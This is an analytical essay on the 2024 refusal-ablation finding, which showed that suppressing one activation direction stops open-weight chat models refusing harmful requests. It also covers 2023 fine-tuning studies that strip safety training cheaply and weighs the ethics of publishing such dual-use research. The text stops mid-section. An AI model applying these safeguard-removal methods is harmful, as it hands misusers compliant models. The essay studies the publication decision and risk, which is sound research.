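# The decision to publish refusal ablation for open-weight models, and the argument that it added little risk

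## What was published in April 2024 and why it raised a dilemma

Refusal ablation makes a chat model stop refusing harmful requests by suppressing one pattern in its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The technique needs no further training and applies to models whose files anyone can download. Five researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, described it on a public forum on 27 April 2024. They believed that publishing it would add little risk because cheap ways of removing the same safeguards already existed. Hobbyists soon adopted the technique under the name "abliteration". Whether the researchers were right depends partly on how developers build and release chat models, and partly on what counts as added risk.

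### How a model comes to refuse

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers set these numbers in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, as weeks or months of exposure to a very large and varied body of data. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to refuse anything. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions in the same style, since both follow questions on the internet.

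Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. A chat model with this training responds to a request for bomb-making instructions by apologising and declining. Researchers call this behaviour refusal.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and that removing knowledge afterwards is hard. Safety fine-tuning comes after pre-training, so it mostly changes which questions the model will answer. The model keeps whatever it learnt about chemistry or computer security, and users can get that knowledge from it if something disables the refusal.

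### Weights on a server and weights on a laptop

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, the public can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that people often call such models "open source", although most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Even without these, anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, study its internals and change it.

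Trained refusal is therefore a different kind of safeguard depending on where the weights are kept. When a company keeps them on its own servers, refusal is one of several safeguards. The company can also filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also reverse an update. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm.

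Almost all of these safeguards are lost once a user downloads the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can choose not to run it. No one monitors the conversations, and no one can recall the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. At release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to stop refusing, and that it would then have no way to add mitigations or revoke access.

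So the only safeguards that come with an open-weight model are in its weights, which the user controls in practice.

Trained refusal still has some value. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, and hosting sites can take down modified copies, which stops many casual misusers. Tse and colleagues argue that frontier-sized models take so much compute and expertise to run and adapt that the risk from them is mainly confined to well-resourced actors. Smaller models are easier to run (the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory). Scarce expertise also offers less protection once someone shares a modified version, which Tse and colleagues note can reach many users who could never have made it themselves.

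### The finding

Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso, Aaquib Syed, Wes Gurnee and Neel Nanda presented the forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), as a preview of a full paper. The work came out of Nanda's stream in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which mentors people entering AI safety research. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), appeared as a preprint on 17 June, with Daniel Paleka and Nina Panickssery as additional authors. The team last revised it on 30 October. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted it for its main track that year.

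The team first tried to trace a "refusal circuit", the particular components of a model that jointly produce a refusal. They found rough outlines of one but learned little from it. They then looked for something coarser, a single feature that many different harmful requests would activate and that would make the model refuse once active.

The researchers tested 13 chat models from several developers, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, a single linear pattern in the activations governed whether the model refused. The models largely complied with harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this pattern, and refused harmless ones when they strengthened it.

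*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* tested refusal ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories from fraud to physical harm. It compared each model's answers with and without ablation and scored every answer in two ways. The first score recorded whether the answer contained a stock refusal phrase. For the second, a separate classifier model judged whether the content was unsafe. The second score was needed because a model that ablation had reduced to gibberish would produce no refusal phrases, so the first score alone would make the ablation look completely successful. With ablation, refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers rose across model families of various makes and sizes.

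For the second half they used 128 harmless requests. With the pattern artificially strengthened, one model refused to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be unethical. They regarded this half as unsurprising given earlier work, but it supports the claim that the pattern causes refusal, since strengthening a pattern that merely accompanied refusal would not be expected to produce refusals.

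The researchers acknowledged limits to their claim. They did not say what the pattern represents. They called it the "refusal direction" for convenience, but it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person would recognise. They also did not know how the model gets from the text of a request to the pattern, or from the pattern to the words of an apology. They were not certain that the finding would hold for later models, which developers might fine-tune by different methods.

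### What the models lost

Arditi and colleagues ran standard ability tests before and after suppressing an internal pattern, and most of the models scored about the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 before the change and 79.8 after it. The two exceptions were Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. General damage to the models would have made the attack less useful to a person with harmful aims, who would have got a compliant but less capable assistant.

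The results were different on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. The largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Some of the questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where trained caution probably raises a model's score, so losing that caution may explain the drop. The drop could also reflect a small loss of accuracy.

Removing a model's refusals leaves it very nearly as capable as before, so people don't have to accept a much weaker model to get one that complies. But the method adds no new abilities and only gives them access to what the model already knew and could do. How much that helps with anything dangerous depends on the model.

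### Why one experiment was both science and attack

Self-deception is a persistent problem in interpretability. Neural networks contain so many patterns that a determined researcher can nearly always find one that looks meaningful, and it is hard to tell an insight from a coincidence. A good check is to act on the supposed insight and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, preferably on a behaviour that someone other than the researcher cares about. Refusal is a good test case because developers put real effort into it and anyone can see whether a model refuses.

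In the discussion under the post, Nanda defended the project as primarily interpretability work, meant to test whether knowledge of a model's internals could accomplish anything on a real task. One commenter replied that removing refusals isn't a useful improvement over existing techniques, so the result gave no reason to trust the underlying theory more. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that the team had picked its target from the fairly small set of practically important behaviours, rather than from anything that happened to be interpretable, and that success under that constraint should count against the suspicion that the field only finds what is easy to find. Shah's argument seems stronger. Beating the best existing tool is one test of a theory, but a correct prediction about a behaviour chosen for its importance is also evidence, even if nobody needs the resulting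 tool.

Nanda himself described a cheaper way to remove a model's guardrails as a real result, "albeit the opposite of useful".

Publication posed a dilemma because the experiment that supported the scientific claim also produced a jailbroken model. To show that the pattern controls refusal, the researchers had to suppress it and see whether the model stopped refusing. They could have published only the harmless half of the work, in which strengthening the pattern produces refusals. That would have shown that the pattern can cause refusal, but not whether refusals depend on it, and other interpretability researchers could have found the rest with one fairly obvious experiment. A finding like this, which serves science or defence but also serves people who intend harm, is called a dual-use result. The defensive use is real, because a developer or regulator who relies on trained refusal in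 an open-weight model has good reason to want to know how little it takes to switch it off.

### Added compared with what

The usual way to weigh such a publication is by its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the marginal risk of a model release as the extent to which the release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same idea applies to the release of a method, and it requires a baseline of existing means for comparison. For refusal ablation, the main baseline is fine-tuning, which could already undo a model's safety training.

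Suppose that 1,000 people want a version of a chat model that never refuses, and that 50 of them have the skill and equipment to produce one by fine-tuning. Somebody then publishes an easier method that 400 of the 1,000 can use, including those 50. Compared with the baseline, the publication has given 350 more people access to such a model, not 400, because 50 could already make one.

Now suppose that one of the original 50 would have uploaded a finished model to a public website even without the publication. All 1,000 people could then have downloaded it, so the new method would add no users instead of 350. Whether that upload would have happened anyway is the question of counterfactual availability. The number of added users also doesn't measure harm. If the model provides only information that these people could find in a library, the 350 extra users may do no more damage than they would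 have done without it.

The example also shows how marginal reasoning can go wrong. Suppose the same 350 people gain access through ten successive publications that each add 35. Each author compares the new method with the previous one and correctly finds the difference small, but all 350 people still gain access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this concern about successive model releases, where increments that look acceptable can compound into a substantial increase in risk.

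Weeks before the April 2024 forum post, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. It concluded that for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, existing research could not yet establish how large that risk was. The decision to publish the post therefore had to be made with a suitable framework but little data. The risk also had to be judged before publication, because a published method is about as hard to recall as published weights.

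Andy Zou, a co-author of earlier work on reading and steering models' internal representations, disputed the method's novelty in the comments, saying his group had already shown that this kind of intervention could jailbreak a model. Panickssery replied that the new work removed refusal with much less damage to the model's coherence, and did so on many more models. If Zou was right, publication revealed less than it seemed to, which supports the argument that it added little risk.

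The comparison with fine-tuning was also unsettled. In the comments, Nanda wanted more benchmarking before claiming confidently that the new method took fewer resources, and he expected it to be superior mostly where memory or computing power was limited. In the later conference version, Arditi and colleagues described the technique as "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning". The difference hardly matters to a laboratory with plenty of hardware. But people with little hardware are the most likely to have been unable to fine-tune a model, so a less demanding method lets more of them remove refusals, unless someone else would have given them a finished model anyway.

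## 2020 to March 2024: what was known about removing safeguards, and how publication was judged

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a new, usually small set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own work, but by April 2024 several research groups had shown that it can also undo safety training. Each group had to decide how much of its work to publish. Other researchers had proposed general tests for such decisions, but none had attacks based on interpretability research in mind.

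### The fine-tuning studies of 2023

Five papers from 2023 supplied most of the evidence. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, got eight open-weight chat models from five organisations to produce harmful content, using one hour on a graphics processor (GPU). Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, and the largest then refused about 1% of harmful requests. Pranav Gade and the same three researchers reported in *BadLlama* that they had undone the safety fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter version, also for less than $200.

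The remaining papers dealt with closed models. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on its own servers, but it let customers fine-tune the models on their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a small set of examples raised the share of test prompts that drew highly harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8%. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reported success rates of up to 95% on GPT-4 for under $245.

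The altered models stayed about as capable as before. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat scored 0.62 on the MMLU exam before the change and 0.63 after it, and Zhan and colleagues found that their altered GPT-4 nearly matched or beat the original on standard tests. So people could already get a compliant model with its abilities intact before refusal ablation. Altering a model also cost very little compared with building one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models from scratch would cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices.

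These papers do not equally support the claims that removing a model's safeguards is possible, that it is cheap for a specialist, and that it is easy for anyone. In later arguments, people often treated the papers as proof of the last claim.

The evidence that safeguards could be removed is very strong. Separate teams removed them from models made by Meta, OpenAI and several smaller developers. Safeguards could even be lost by accident. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset with no harmful purpose, the model gave highly harmful answers to 31.8% of their test prompts.

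The papers also give good evidence that removing safeguards was cheap for specialists. The $200 that Lermen and colleagues reported covers generating the training examples and renting a GPU, but not the researchers' own knowledge or the hours they spent finding settings that worked. The computing time needed was also falling. *Badllama 3* (2024), which appeared three months after the refusal post, put it at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

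None of the five papers tested whether people without training in machine learning could remove a chat model's safeguards, because the researchers did the work themselves. Two of their observations still suggest that lack of skill was a weaker barrier than it looks. OpenAI's service handled the training, so a customer needed no hardware and less engineering. Lermen and colleagues also pointed out that their kind of fine-tuning produces a small file that other people can download and add to their own copy of a model, so one specialist could supply any number of users.

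However, each of these routes depended on someone else, because OpenAI could monitor or change its service and a specialist had to be willing to upload the file. For specialists, cheap fine-tuning was enough to support the April 2024 argument. For everyone else, the argument also required either that fine-tuning was easy or that someone was already sharing the results, and the 2023 papers established neither.

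The studies measured how often a model complied. They didn't measure harm, and none tried to estimate uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. Qi and colleagues called their own assessment "somewhat conceptual" because it scored inappropriate content without regard to how much damage the content could do. Lermen and colleagues thought the misuse risk from models of that generation was limited and worried mainly about more capable successors.

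### What the groups published and what they withheld

Lermen and colleagues considered the danger that someone would use their altered model directly, or would repeat the work and misuse the result. They kept the altered weights private, took steps to protect them from theft, and withheld the training data and the exact method. They offered their test questions to anyone who asked. Their paper names the general technique, which is widely used for harmless purposes. An experienced practitioner could probably have reconstructed the rest, so the withholding mostly affected people who would have needed detailed instructions.

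Qi and colleagues informed OpenAI before publishing. They withheld their most realistic harmful prompts and nearly all the raw answers, some of which contained what might have been real links to malicious websites. They also reported results on a public set of less practical prompts so that others could check the work. They planned to release their code without the data needed for a jailbreak, and argued that this "does not significantly alter the accessibility of this attack", since ordinary fine-tuning already compromised safety.

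That is a marginal-risk argument, made half a year before the one about refusal ablation. It was also easier to make, because the code ran a standard procedure that people could already run, so releasing it could add little, whereas refusal ablation was a different procedure.

Yang and colleagues were much more open about their method. They described how they built the training data and which settings they used, and argued in their ethics statement that without transparency, malicious people might exploit the weakness in secret. They wanted developers to keep releasing open models and to make them safer.

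Groups with nearly the same finding made quite different choices within weeks of each other, which suggests that the field had no settled norm. All of them explained their choices, which was more than many researchers did. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of research on the security of language technology, found that most papers treat dual use or misuse as an afterthought, if they mention it at all.

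Telling a developer in advance is useful if the developer can respond. OpenAI ran the service that Qi and colleagues had attacked and could tighten it, and the researchers accepted that this might make their experiments harder to repeat. They had some evidence that tightening was needed, because none of their attacks had triggered OpenAI's existing moderation. They also tried mixing safety examples into the customer's training data, which reduced the harm but left the models less safe than the originals. Testing models after fine-tuning could miss harmful behavior. One of their altered models gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test prompts in a normal check, but to 63.3% when the prompts contained a hidden trigger.

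Meta had no such option with Llama 2, because its weights were already public. In their ethics section, Lermen and colleagues do not mention warning Meta. They noted that Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes its safety training at length but does not discuss deliberate fine-tuning to undo it. They recommended that developers evaluate that risk before deciding to release weights.

### Attackers, defenders and the software analogy

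The debate about publishing dangerous AI research began before these attacks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and at first held back the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news or fake reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later.

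OpenAI's critics drew on computer security too. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that people in this debate had borrowed from computer security without checking whether its assumptions held for AI.

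They proposed weighing what a publication gives to attackers against what it gives to defenders. An attacker gains nothing from a paper if he would have worked out the idea himself, or if he can't understand or apply it. They used the term "Goldilocks zone" for the people who gain most, those skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The form of publication affects who falls into the zone. A scientific insight alone mainly helps capable people who came close to finding it themselves. Code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help those who couldn't afford the training.

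The added risk from publishing refusal ablation would come from people who could apply a published method but could neither invent it nor fine-tune a model. A forum post that only explained the finding would help fewer of them than a finished tool. However, Shevlane and Dafoe warned that even a publication without practical tools often leads to further work that makes the findings easier to apply.

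Defenders benefit from a publication under more demanding conditions. They must not already know about the problem, an effective fix must be possible, people must work on it, and it must be easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

Flaws are harder to fix in some other fields. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the whole lock system. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Anyone could read the paper at once, but owners could only fix the problem one building at a time.

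Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be hard to fix because they exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely might mean monitoring everybody's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. This conclusion covered only security, and they said that a decision about publishing would also have to consider the other benefits of open science.

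An attack on an open-weight model exploits a technical weakness rather than a social one, but it still resembles the lock case more than the software case, because even a perfect fix would protect only future releases.

In this framework, the earlier fine-tuning papers make it less likely that publishing refusal ablation enabled many new attackers. They also make the publication less useful as a warning, because any developer who had read them already knew that modest fine-tuning could remove trained refusal. Defenders could still learn where in the model the weakness lay, but that would be valuable only if it helped someone design a stronger safeguard.

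One part of the framework contradicts the argument of April 2024. Shevlane and Dafoe said researchers should not excuse a publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that it adds little to the existing literature. They said researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. If every group reasons that others will publish anyway, they all publish, even when each would have preferred general restraint.

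This objection seems right about future papers, since a shared rule would change what other groups do, but it is less convincing about papers that already exist. No rule adopted in April 2024 could have withdrawn the fine-tuning studies, and it would be odd to ignore them when estimating risk. The objection still has some force, though, because each new paper adds to the literature that researchers can cite to justify the next. Shevlane and Dafoe also advised judging a line of research by the methods likely to grow out of it. Some people had dismissed the worry about GPT-2 because its text was hard to control, but researchers soon began to solve that problem.

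*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) gives a more favourable view of the software analogy. It reports that security researchers overwhelmingly support work on dual-use security and privacy tools, because the functions that criminals misuse also protect dissidents and journalists, and because people have to study a harm to reduce it. It suggests that parts of this reasoning may apply to AI misuse, depending on the context. The argument about studying harm applies fairly well to refusal ablation. The argument about protection applies less well, because a privacy tool protects the person who runs it, whereas a chat model without refusals protects few people directly.

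### What worried interpretability researchers

Interpretability researchers had also debated whether to publish their work, but removing safeguards was not their main concern. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether research into the computations inside neural networks might speed up AI capabilities (what AI systems can do) more than it helped alignment (the effort to make such systems act as people intend).

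They described several ways this could happen. A finding might directly show how to build a better model, or it might give other researchers the idea for one. Two papers on improving models had named work on "induction heads", a mechanism studied by interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic, as a core motivation. Interpretability tools might also let engineers test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan thought the effect had been small so far, but suspected this was because the tools were still poor, and that better tools would help both sides.

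They weighed this against the ordinary benefits of publishing: other people can build on the work and find its mistakes, newcomers can enter the field, and academics take it more seriously. They recommended "differential publishing", in which work with a high potential to advance capabilities would go at first to a few trusted people, while low-risk work would be shared widely. They ranked the options from fewest readers to most: a private document, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, then a preprint or conference paper. They also warned that a post that spreads on social media may not fit this ranking.

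Their list of minor risks included hype, developers training models to pass published safety tests, and future AI systems reading the research, but not people using a finding to do harm. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they invited to respond and later the lead author of the work on open-weight risk management, did raise that risk. He wrote that hazardous work carries "inherent risks from misuse and copycatting", and that it may often be better to avoid research that is too risky to publish, but he said nothing more about misuse. Almost all the concern in the post and its comments was about faster progress in AI capabilities.

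The respondents disagreed widely even about that. One thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all such work. Nate Soares said that if he could coordinate everyone, he would have interpretability researchers share freely among themselves and keep their results from the outside world. In the comments, James Payor thought that researchers were already publishing too much. Another commenter responded to such worries by arguing that publication would help interpretability catch up with capabilities, which had far more people working on it.

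A commenter on the post distinguished specific danger from vague danger, which fits the refusal result better than the post itself does. A physicist with a specific reason to think that work on nuclear fission could produce a bomb should perhaps withhold it, but it would be pointless to stop publishing physics because some of it might one day be useful for weapons. Most interpretability papers are unobjectionable by this standard, but publishing refusal ablation is harder to justify because the researchers had demonstrated the harmful use themselves.

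Nanda, in whose research stream the refusal work later began, also responded. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish, because research that could directly cause harm if published was "probably just not worth doing". He was writing about capabilities, though taken literally the remark also counts against a project whose main experiment produces a jailbroken model. In the same reply, he called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard and argued against secrecy. He thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. Refusal ablation improved understanding and made no model more capable, so it does well on that test.

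The ranking of readerships also helps little when the danger is misuse. Hobbhahn and Chan rated an alignment forum as relatively safe because an unusually high share of its readers care about alignment. That makes sense if the concern is the number of capabilities researchers who pick up an idea. With a jailbreak, however, one capable reader can build a tool and share it, which can undo the advantage of a well-chosen audience.

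### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone claiming that open models raise a particular risk should work through these steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work in different ways.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain material.
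4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the answers so far.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step requires a baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed more than one. An analyst can compare an open model with what is already available, such as information a person can find through a search engine, or with a more restricted release, such as a closed model that a company runs on its own servers. The second comparison requires assessing how well the company's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues cited the results of Qi and colleagues as a reason not to assume that closed models are safe.

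Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the steps. The studies covered phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake sexual images of real people, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. The same gap prevents anyone from concluding that the risk is low, so a researcher who wanted to show that a new method added little risk would also have needed evidence.

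They worked through two cases themselves and reached a different conclusion on each. They judged the added risk to be low for the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, attackers had long had tools for the task, and defenders could use the new models too.

They judged that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, even though people had made such images with Photoshop for years and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and once somebody shared such a model, people without expertise could use it far more easily than Photoshop.

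This second case counts against the argument that an easier method adds little risk if people could already do the same thing. Skilled people could already make the images, but the easier tool still made the problem much worse. The comparison is limited because the image is itself the harm, whereas a person who gets dangerous instructions from a chat model still has to carry them out. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for biological weapons, compared with the internet. How much an easier method matters therefore depends a good deal on the type of misuse.

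In another respect, the framework favours the researchers who published refusal ablation. Kapoor and colleagues treated users' ability to fine-tune away safety training as a basic property of open models. If they were right, trained refusal hardly counts as an existing defence, and most of the risk arises when a developer releases the weights. A later method for removing refusals could then add only convenience, though the case of the fake images shows that convenience can matter.

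Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete guide to release decisions. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it covers only misuses that people have already thought of. It also does not solve the problem of getting several parties to act together.

### Questions for the refusal result

Somebody deciding in April 2024 whether to publish the refusal result could have drawn a fairly specific list of questions from this work:

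- How many people could apply refusal ablation but could not fine-tune a model? Nobody had counted them, and the 2023 papers had tested only what researchers could do.
- How many of those people could simply download a model that somebody else had already altered?
- What would they do with it, and how much more would it help them than a search engine? The answer might differ between, say, harassment and biological weapons.
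- Would developers learn anything they could act on, given that they already knew about fine-tuning and could not repair the copies in circulation?
- How much of the work did the scientific claim require the researchers to release? Describing the finding, publishing code and uploading altered models would each help a different group of people.
- Would the researchers be content for every group with a slightly easier attack to publish it for the same reason?

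## April to December 2024: the authors' argument that publication added little risk

In the ethics section of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and his co-authors asked whether it was "net good to publish a novel way to jailbreak a model's weights" and concluded that disclosure introduced no new risk. By the October 2024 version of the full paper, they had conceded that refusal ablation made jailbreaking slightly easier, but denied that it made much difference to the risk of open-weight models. The later position is easier to defend. But the size of the difference depends on how many people gain access, and they gave a figure for the cost of computing instead.

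### The argument in the forum post

The argument in the post has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can already undo the safety fine-tuning of an open-weight chat model cheaply, by fine-tuning it on malicious examples.
2. Refusal ablation is even simpler and cheaper, but it is not the first way to jailbreak a model's weights.
3. Every chat model in the study has a publicly available base model, which never had any safety training.
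4. Therefore, disclosing refusal ablation introduces no new risk.

In the summary at the top of the post, the researchers mentioned only fine-tuning, so their argument depended mostly on the first premise. All three premises were well founded. The researchers cited the 2023 fine-tuning studies by Yang et al. and Lermen et al., and anyone could check whether a developer had released a base model.

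The conclusion still follows only if a new way to get something adds no risk when people can already get it another way, which is often false. If a shop starts selling lock picks in a town where people could already order them by post, burglars gain no new ability, but more people may own lock picks and some may use them. "New risk" can mean a new kind of harm or more of an existing one. The premises show that refusal ablation added no new kind of harm, but not that the amount of harm stayed the same. The second premise even gives some reason to expect an increase, because people usually do more of something when it becomes simpler and cheaper.

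In the comments, Nanda argued that refusals mattered for limiting misuse because developers would eventually have models that could help terrorists make better bioweapons, though he didn't think such models existed yet. The ethics section leaves out this argument. He was replying to a reader who had complained that safety researchers shouldn't take refusals so seriously, because a model that does what its user asks is hardly misaligned and many refusals only enforce corporate censorship. Nanda agreed that much of the censorship was silly.

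If he was right about that, a jailbroken model from April 2024 could do only limited damage, however many people had one. This supports publication better than any of the three premises, since it doesn't depend on who was able to fine-tune, but it applies only until more capable models arrive. The method would still be public then, and although the researchers weren't certain that it would work on future models, they couldn't ensure that it wouldn't. They could reply that people would be able to fine-tune those models too, but that reply depends on the argument's first premise.

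### What changed in the paper

Arditi and colleagues rewrote the argument for the full paper. In the October 2024 version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can already jailbreak open-weight models by fine-tuning them.
2. Refusal ablation is simpler, and it can jailbreak a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing.
3. It therefore "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking such models.
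4. Even so, it does not substantially change the risk of releasing them.

The researchers dropped their point about base models and their claim that there was no new risk. They now accepted that easier access adds risk, but argued that the increase was small. This is a better argument because it doesn't assume that a second route to the same thing adds nothing. It depends instead on an estimate of the added risk, which they stated as a belief. The $5 price shows how little money the method requires from someone who already knows how to use it, but not how many people wanted something that cheap.

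The paper also shifts the question from whether disclosure added risk, as in the post, to whether the method changes the risk of releasing open-weight models. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose that releasing a chat model's weights causes 100 units of expected harm, and that 95 of them would occur even if fine-tuning were the only way to remove the safeguards. Refusal ablation then accounts for 5% of the risk of release, which a developer deciding whether to release the model could reasonably call insubstantial. But the researchers were deciding whether to publish the method, so the other 95 units were irrelevant. They had to weigh the 5 units, added up over every model on which the method worked, against the benefits of publishing.

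The paper's comparison has some merit. A developer who releases weights after the fine-tuning studies has accepted that some users will remove the safeguards, so most of the responsibility arguably lies with the developer. But this argument is about blame, and a publication can still cause harm when someone else is mostly to blame.

Any rethinking also came too late to affect the decision. The post had linked to a demonstration notebook with code that readers could run, so the method had been public for seven weeks when the first version of the paper appeared, and for six months by the October version.

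Arditi and colleagues made a bolder claim about the technique even as their claim about risk became more modest. They didn't compare it with fine-tuning in the abstract of the July preprint, but in the NeurIPS abstract they claimed to have improved on fine-tuning. Researchers have to show in a conference paper that their method improves on earlier ones, but their ethics statement is more reassuring if the improvement is slight.

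### Whether fine-tuning put jailbroken models within reach

The 2023 studies established the first premise only for specialists. Concluding that refusal ablation added nothing requires showing that everyone else could already get a jailbroken model another way.

Nanda had an answer to this, although it doesn't appear in the post's ethics section. In a later review, which he wrote under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, he recalled that the team had some discussion about whether publishing was a net good. He had thought it was clearly fine, because anyone who really wanted a jailbroken model would fine-tune one, and with open models only one person had to do this and upload the result for everyone else to have it too. He has since said that he misjudged the demand.

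This is the best argument any of the authors has given for publication, because it supplies what the first premise lacks and makes the number of people who can fine-tune almost irrelevant.

The argument depends on somebody doing this for each model that people want. In the earlier example, 50 people can fine-tune a model and 400 can use the easier method. Suppose each of them independently has a 10% chance of altering a particular popular model and uploading the result. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The easier method raises this only slightly, to nearly 100%.

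For an obscure model, each person's chance might be only 0.5%. With 50 people, the chance of at least one upload is then 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 400 people it is about 87%, so the easier method has turned a jailbroken version of this model from unlikely to likely. These numbers are invented, and real people's decisions are not independent, because many will not bother once somebody else has uploaded a version. Still, they show that Nanda's argument works very well for the best-known models, which are also the ones that most people would want to misuse, but less well for models with few users and for the first days after a release, when the one motivated person may not have uploaded a version yet.

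A specialist's uploaded fine-tuned model might also be less capable than the original, or might still refuse some requests. The fine-tuning studies found little loss of ability, so this probably matters little. A hosting site could also take the upload down, which matters more when few people can replace it. An easier method lets many more people upload another copy, or make their own and never upload it.

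Without limits, the argument would also imply that publishing a one-click jailbreaking program or uploading a jailbroken model adds no risk, since some other capable person would always have done the same. Few of the researchers who had kept their own altered weights private would have accepted that. Lermen and colleagues withheld theirs, which makes sense only if they thought that others might not release similar weights, or might release them later.

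### Whether a public base model is a substitute

The third premise is that base models are a different substitute. They have no refusals to remove, so someone who wants an uncensored model can apparently just download a base model.

But a base model only continues text, so someone who wants a phishing email would have to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with one, and might need several tries. A jailbroken chat model writes the email when asked, answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes the user points out, which makes it much easier for a person with little skill to use.

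The premise is stronger for knowledge, most of which is already in the base model. A patient and skilled user could extract much of it, and such users are the most worrying where serious weapons are concerned. An expert could therefore use a base model as a fair substitute for an ablated one, though it would serve a beginner poorly.

The premise can be repaired, but the repaired version adds nothing to the first premise because it also relies on fine-tuning. Someone could train the base model to follow instructions on a dataset with no refusals, which would produce a helpful assistant that had never learnt to decline. This may well take more work than fine-tuning the chat model, which can already follow instructions.

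The point about base models also applies just to the models in the study. The researchers wrote only that all the chat models "we consider here" had public base models. Readers could use the method on other models, including any whose developer had released the chat version alone. The paper leaves out the point about base models, which weakens its argument very little.

### Whether a method can be simpler and still add little

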